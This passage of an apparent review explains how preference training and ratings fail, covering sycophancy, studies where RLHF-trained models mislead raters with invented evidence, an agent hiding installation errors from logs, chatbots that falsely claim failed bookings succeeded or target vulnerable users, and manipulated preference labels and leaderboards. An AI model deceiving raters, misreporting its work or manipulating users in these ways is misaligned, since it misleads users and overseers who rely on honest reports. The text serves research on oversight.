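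The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

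Changing how much each signal counts toward the reward can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreeing answers, while a signal based on users' clicks scores agreeing answers 1 higher. If the click signal makes up 20% of the total reward, corrections come out ahead by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If it makes up 40%, agreeing answers come out ahead by 0.1, and training makes the policy more sycophantic even though neither signal has become more biased.

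OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. As *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, the company's offline evaluations missed the problem, and its instructions to testers covered tone and style but not sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because of positive results from A/B tests, in which the company compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users.

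The A/B tests measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. If flattery increases users' approval, it will improve both the reward and the test results. The testers' doubts were more useful evidence because the testers judged the model's behaviour by a different standard.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its training methods and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy, and would add more safeguards for honesty. In its second account, OpenAI said far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use would become a more important part of its safety work. These were plans, not measured improvements. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and outsiders would need the training signals to check it.

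### Warmth as a legitimate preference

One could object that people are entitled to prefer a friendly adviser, so a developer who treats all warmth as a bias ignores a real preference.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment suggests that warmth doesn't cause the harm. It varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. A chatbot could therefore say it understands why someone is worried about their stomach and still tell them to stop taking ibuprofen and call a doctor.

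A harder version of the objection is that people may also legitimately want the endorsement. Friends often take each other's side, and people consider this normal. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result from other experiments, whose participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. People who ask for encouragement and know they are getting it are making a reasonable choice. Many of these participants seem to have mistaken encouragement for an impartial assessment, so their high ratings are poor evidence that they would have knowingly chosen encouragement.

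Warmth may be harder to separate from endorsement in training than in a single reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. They also trained a small model themselves, using an AI judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the same model trained with rubrics that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. The result is a reason to write rubrics carefully, for example by giving credit for kindness only if the answer also corrects any serious mistake.

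### Progress in newer models

Newer models were already doing better on some tests in 2023. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 changed its answer on 86% of the questions in Sharma and colleagues' study, while GPT-4 did so on 32%. The more capable models in the study also tended to lose less accuracy.

A model that resists pressure on factual questions may still flatter users. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the finished models abandoned correct answers less often than their earliest versions did, but were much more likely to match users' opinions and protect users' self-image. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. However, the leading commercial models among the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested still affirmed users far more than people did. The studies use different questions and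 definitions, so their percentages can't be combined into a trend.

Personalisation could also undo some of the progress. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophantic agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality and views also increased it, even when that person was not the user. Long analytical text with no personal details slightly reduced it. A model that performs well in a test without any history may therefore become more sycophantic once it has information about the user.

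## Errors that raters fail to notice

A careful rater who isn't swayed by length or flattery can still pick the wrong answer. If an answer about ibuprofen gives a false maximum dose and quotes a leaflet that doesn't exist, a rater who doesn't know the correct dose has no reason to reject it. Raters can only reward what looks right to them, even if a developer removes every other bias.

Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth. The raters hadn't necessarily been careless, because a fake grasp looked much like a real one from the camera's position.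 The fix was easy because the researchers had noticed the trick and could give raters a better view. An error in a long program is harder to notice, and there may be no similar way to help raters see it.

### Reading questions and programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

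The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This resembled how raters had behaved in a pilot study, where they mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

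People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
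|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' accuracy before and after RLHF | 57.1% → 41.5% | 59.2% → 51.8% | 68.7% → 54.3% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters in the study approved more outputs, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, a relative increase of about 60% in both cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

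Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540) and ran slightly more tests on them. The decline was also widespread: between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors, depending on the task and reward.

The raters' comments suggest why they missed the errors. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with convincing invented quotations and statistics. The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its fault was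 easy to find.

### What the models had learned

The raters' time limit and the reward both complicate the conclusion that the models had learned to persuade people. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and the raters had three. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the decline by itself, but raters with more time might have caught the invented quotations. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability.

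The programming model never trained on human judgments. It learned to pass simple tests, and the raters happened to use simple tests too. This reward was a realistic stand-in for human judgment in one respect, because it correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The result shows that raters can fail when they share a weakness with the reward, even if the model has no information about people. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

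The reading experiment has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program cut off each story after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left too little text to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story text. Because the policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, the policy could do little to raise its score except sound convincing.

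Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other information to go on. Hurried raters often judge text they haven't fully read, so withholding the story from the reward model is a defensible way to simulate weak supervision. Withholding most of it from the policy is harder to defend, because a developer would normally want the policy to be able to answer.

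Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the story again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance. They say the policy was no longer exploiting the reward model in this last test, because accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. But the original finding didn't depend on accuracy falling, and a policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays flat may still be learning to sound right.

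Chandna and colleagues' corrected policy still gave wrong answers 28% of the time. They didn't repeat the human study, which would be needed to tell whether those answers had become more convincing. They also didn't repeat the programming experiment, whose code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read.

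The original study is therefore good evidence that people can miss errors even with the passage or the program in front of them. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, because being right may be the easier way to get reward when a policy has the information it needs.

### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when raters can't see everything a system does. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web, for example, usually sees the answer but not all the pages it is based on.

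Let G be the true value of a sequence of events, and G_obs the value a rater expects after seeing only the visible part. The rater can make two kinds of error:

- Overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- Underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs instead of the highest average G. Lang and colleagues compare this policy with the truly best one and define two ways it can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the best one, and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy is worse than the best one, but raters underestimate it less, because it gives up real value to look better to them.

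They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the truly best policy looks worse to raters than another policy does. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see. The result also covers DPO, which learns from the same choices. A policy counts as deceptive here if it scores better by causing false beliefs, whether or not it intends to.

In one example, an agent installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

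Suppose installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have never tried to install it (worth 1) or to have hidden a failure (worth −5), so the rater values the log at −2.

| | True value if it works | True value if it fails | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | – | – | 1 | −2 |
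| Try, and log any error | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 11 | −5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects a policy that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 points on average over all attempts. This would not happen if the rater thought a silent log meant a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6, because the rater would then prefer logging errors to hiding them.

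However, suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater estimates the value of stopping at −4.4. Trying and logging the error is worth only −2.5, but it looks better to the rater than stopping, so RLHF trains the agent to do it. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail so that the rater won't suspect it of hiding something.

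A developer who knows what raters believe can build those beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases and obtained the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to work out how much they valued each outcome separately. The method would be harder to use with real raters, because their beliefs vary and nobody knows them exactly.

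### Critiques, evidence and debate

Another approach is to help raters notice errors. In a written critique, a second model lists the faults it finds in an output, and the rater checks whether they are real. Checking a claim that line 40 of a long program fails on an empty list is much easier than finding that fault unaided. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Debate is meant to expose false answers by giving each model a reason to find its opponent's mistakes.

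*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critics that look for more faults also tend to invent more. Debate had helped only when the debaters knew things the judge didn't.

For their own experiments on fact-checking, Jain and colleagues trained a model to search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim in a sentence and give a verdict. They then showed different parts of this material to separate groups of about 70 online raters. The table shows how often raters were right on the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Unassisted people did better than the model on these sentences.

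| What raters saw | When the model's verdict was right | When the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Debate between opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The full explanation helped most when the model was right, but it made people over-reliant, so they made more mistakes when the model was wrong than they would have made alone. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score had the same effect. The benefits and the harm roughly cancelled out. Only quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, probably because raters still had to reach their own verdict. The small rise in accuracy when the model was wrong wasn't significant.

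The debate avoided over-reliance but gave no benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it. Each side presented its case once and couldn't reply to the other. The result is therefore weak evidence about longer debates, in which one side could point out that the other had invented a quotation.

The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, average unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and raters did significantly worse when shown the model's full analysis, verdict and confidence than with no help.

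Jain and colleagues also used the model's verdict when the model was confident and the majority verdict of human raters when it wasn't. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quoted evidence. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round, when the raters had less practice, which may explain some of the difference.

AI assistance can improve people's judgments overall even when they rely on it too much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with an AI assistant that was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Assisted reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice. Assistance is probably more useful when the assistant is usually right, but people then get the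 least practice at catching its mistakes.

### More time and more expertise

Longer review gives raters time to check claims instead of judging how plausible they sound. This works for some tasks, such as answering the questions in QuALITY, where a patient reader can find the answer in the passage. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

Combining several people's judgments can also help. In Jain and colleagues' first round, the majority judgment was right for 80.6% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals. This works only if enough raters can recognise the right answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave online participants questions from several existing tests. On QuALITY, the majority answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for individuals. On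 Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, the figures were only 12.5% and 9.5%. Adding more people without the relevant knowledge would probably have helped little.

Experts could judge such questions better, but they are expensive, so a developer might ask them to check only a sample. Lang and colleagues mention research on how best to combine cheap judgments from raters who see little with expensive judgments from raters who see everything. However, Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look through a few examples can be misled in the same way as other raters.

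### Judging after the consequences

Some bad advice looks good until someone follows it. A person who reads a soothing answer about ibuprofen may rate it highly that evening and regret it after a week of bleeding. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking for the judgment after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so their method simulates them:

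1. The system advises a user.
2. The user, who may also be simulated, decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates what happens next.
4. The rater judges the advice with knowledge of the outcome.

In ordinary RLHF, a system can raise its score by making the rater too optimistic about what will happen. Hindsight simulation can prevent this by using a model that predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the system can't influence the prediction by exaggerating. Its advice then affects the outcome only through the user's decisions.

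Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot that had access to the details of three products, while the customer had to ask for them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. An unsuitable purchase was worth −1 to the customer and buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

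The team trained some chatbots on judgments made immediately after the conversation and others on judgments made after the outcome. For the chatbots trained on immediate judgments, satisfaction rose during training while the value to the customer fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Unlike the policy in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, this chatbot had all the information it needed to tell the truth.

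A language model made all the training judgments, but 200 people then tried two of the finished chatbots. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
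| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one had served them much worse. A rater comparing the two conversations at that point could easily have preferred the worse one. The large differences that appeared later are good evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome is clear.

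It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations. If the simulator omitted the risk of ulcers from ibuprofen, it would show the rater a healthy patient, and training would favour a reassuring answer. The system would gain nothing by misleading the rater, but its advice would still be wrong. Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product.

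### Systems that outperform their raters

Raters most need help when the system is better at the task than they are, but it is then hard for them to add anything. Xu and colleagues compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On 952 test questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, the majority's answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the study's questions.

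Those questions were also hard to identify, because the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right. Using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. More capable models would probably leave fewer such questions, at least for raters without specialist training.

Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which wasn't significant. They had mostly learned to accept the model's correct answers rather than to reject its wrong ones, which is the important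 skill for oversight.

Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people about the parts where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but deception detection did not improve. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation rather than whether the AI system in it was being deceptive. Splitting up a task can therefore hide a fault that is visible only in the whole.

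In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace some human judgments. But someone still has to choose the tests for a program, and the policy trained on two simple tests learned to pass simple tests without its programs becoming more correct. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. These judgments are easier to make carefully because there are fewer of them.

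Where people still have to judge the output itself, their approval is hard to interpret without knowing how often they are wrong. Suppose half of a model's programs are wrong and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. With the false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured, 27% of approved programs would be wrong before training and 37% afterwards. The approval rate would also rise, so a developer who tracked only approval would think the model had improved.

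Developers can estimate raters' error rates by giving raters outputs with known faults, and should repeat this after training because the rates can change. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that remain after training. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to detect errors from a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this method had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from the RLHF experiment.

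## Manipulation of ratings by trained systems and by outsiders

Ratings can be distorted by manipulation as well as by honest mistakes, such as a rater missing an invented quotation. People who benefit from influencing ratings may deliberately submit false ones, and developers may tune a model for the procedure behind a public ranking. A system trained on approval can also learn to manipulate its users without anyone intending it, because training rewards it for influencing their ratings.

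### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what can happen when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of signal OpenAI had added before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the feedback. After each round of conversations, a training method called KTO made well-rated kinds of answer more likely and badly rated kinds less likely. KTO suits clicks because it learns from single answers labelled good or bad, while DPO needs pairs of answers.

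| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as drug use or violence | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
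| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice followed by a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| A user's political question reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had behaved acceptably in most of these conversations. Google Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under the same training.

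These results assume that every user rewards harmful answers. Williams and colleagues dropped that assumption in the first setting, where it was least realistic. They gave some users backgrounds implying that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and gave the rest backgrounds implying that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible users rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the policy learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that this also happened when the backgrounds didn't describe these users as gullible.

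The formula for the best policy under RLHF helps to explain why being rare did so little to protect vulnerable users. It adjusts the odds of each answer separately for every prompt and doesn't depend on how many users send that kind of prompt. KTO uses a different objective, but the same reasoning applies. A policy that can recognise vulnerable users from what they write can treat them differently without losing approval from the other 98%.

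Targeting also makes the harm easy to miss in a random sample. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the starting model.

A policy usually has less information about paid annotators than about users, whose questions reveal a good deal about them. Annotators judge answers to other people's prompts, which contain no information about the annotators, so the policy can exploit only the weaknesses that most annotators share.

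### Filtering with a model judge

One remedy is to have another model remove the harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One asked it a general question about harm, and another gave it a list of principles. A third had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth trained the policy on the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

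The judge recognised most of the harmful answers in the conversations about temptation and politics, but the policy still learned to give them, apparently by generalising from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. The harm in the other two settings was subtler, so the judge missed much of it. Filtering stopped the policy from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The simulated users still disliked hearing about errors, so any way of avoiding the subject continued to earn approval if it got past the judge.

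Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total. The models did score better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check either, because when the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user.

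### What simulated users can show

The experiment is good evidence that training can find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, provided the policy can recognise them. It doesn't show how many real users reward such answers. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so, and they call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic. Real users' signs of vulnerability are also probably less consistent than those in the backgrounds a language model wrote for the experiment.

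Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough. This answers much of the objection, because the 2% result doesn't depend on how a typical user behaves. Such a minority plausibly exists, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a conflict. But Williams and colleagues tested targeting only in the conversations about temptation. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive, and hard to justify ethically if the chatbot might encourage someone to take drugs.

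Training can also amplify a trait that raters don't favour. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that when a trait accompanies better answers, raters who choose those answers also select for the trait.

### Persuading the public and misleading a rater

AI systems can be very persuasive when instructed to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again.

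Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI system raised it by about 21p.

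The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

These experiments don't show that AI systems mislead raters. The researchers measured whether people changed their minds about a policy, which people may do for good reasons. A rater instead judges the answer itself, often beside a competing answer, and may have instructions, sources or tests to check it with. The systems were also told to persuade, so the results don't show that preference training makes a model persuasive.

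People hardly noticed false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. A rater who has to pick the more informative answer could easily make the same mistake and count false claims as informative.

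Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about public opinion but not about ratings, because developers usually record ratings within minutes.

### False labels in preference data

Someone who wants to influence a model can deliberately choose the worse answer. Unlike random errors, false labels that all favour the same answer can reverse a majority well before they make up half of the data. If honest raters choose the better answer with probability p, and a share q of all labels are false votes for the other answer, the better answer keeps its majority only while:

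q < 1 − 1/(2p)

If 80% of honest raters prefer the warning about ulcers, false labels must exceed 37.5% of all labels to reverse the result. The threshold is 16.7% if 60% prefer the warning, and only 3.8% if 52% do. A developer therefore cannot treat any single percentage of false labels as safe in every case.

The share of false labels in a whole dataset can also understate the damage to one topic. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons are about painkillers, and 500 of those 1,000 have false labels. Only 0.5% of the labels in the dataset are false, but half of the labels about painkillers are. Developers can guard against this by checking agreement within each topic, collecting several people's judgments of the same pair and limiting how many labels any one person contributes.

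Feedback from ordinary users is harder to protect, because the developer knows less about who gives it. Williams and colleagues warn that users of a personalised system could train it, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile. Tests on other users wouldn't reveal the behaviour.

### Raters who use language models

Paid raters can save time by asking a language model which answer is better. The label may well be correct, but the developer has paid for human judgment and unknowingly received AI feedback.

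If many raters use the same model, its biases spread through the data. Suppose people are evenly split between an answer with a list and one without, but 30% of raters copy the choice of a model that picks the list 90% of the time. The list then wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62% of comparisons.

The usual quality checks may even favour raters who rely on a language model. A model often gives the same answer when it is given the same question twice, and raters who use the same model will tend to agree with each other. A developer who gives more weight to consistent raters could therefore end up giving more weight to the model's answers.

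Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for all participants to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations. In a rating task, this would make it harder for raters to give the responses to a chatbot to judge, but they could still retype or photograph them. It might be better to include some pairs on which popular models choose wrongly and careful people choose correctly. Companies publish very little of their preference data, so outsiders can't tell how often raters use chatbots.

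### How votes become public ratings

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, which gives each AI model a latent score, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site calculates ratings. The site counts each victory as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss. It then converts the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings and fixes one reference model at a set value. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

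Small leads like this make the order at the top fragile. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, then confirmed the result by recalculating the ratings without those votes. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that less than 0.3% was enough on most of the platforms. The MT-bench ranking, which used expert raters and carefully prepared prompts, was noticeably more stable.

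This is a worst case, because the method picks the most influential votes to remove. Removing the same number at random would rarely matter, and an outsider can't delete other people's votes. The result shows that the leading models were nearly tied, which is a good reason not to conclude much from first place, but it isn't evidence that anyone cheated.

### False votes and the defences against them

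Adding false votes takes more effort. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena to estimate that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a chosen model. The paper also cites other work that puts the number at a few hundred.

The site hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. However, the simulation team could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer, so hiding the names offers little protection against a determined voter. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The team worked with the site's developers on further defences, which by the team's own analysis make an attack much more expensive.

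Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes:

- In September 2025, the site began removing votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous.
- In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity. The rankings hardly changed.
- By March 2026, it allowed only the person who had written a prompt to vote on the resulting videos. Previously, other members of its online community could vote as well.

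The small effect of the January changes is mildly reassuring, but it is no evidence about false votes the filters miss. A filter for anomalous patterns may also exclude honest voters with unusual tastes.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also gain an advantage without false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models and found that some companies were testing many unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They say they began investigating after a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

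Choosing the highest-rated of several submitted models is best-of-N applied to whole models, and it selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a company submits ten identical models, and each rating has a standard error of 11 points, about the same as in Singh and colleagues' own tests on the site. On average, the highest rating will be about 17 points too high. With 27 identical models, the error grows to about 22 points.

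Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied publicly that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. However, one pair of models can't show how large that benefit usually is.

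The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, by roughly half if half of the votes behind a rating were cast after the selection. But they don't remove the advantage of a version that really appeals more to voters.

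The operators consider that advantage legitimate. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". The argument is good if voters prefer the answers that serve them best. But voters on Chatbot Arena also favoured answers that endorsed users' invalid moral claims, and a company that picks versions by their votes will tend to select for such endorsement too. Style-controlled ranking can remove the effect of length or formatting, but not the effect of endorsing those claims.

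### Access to voters' prompts

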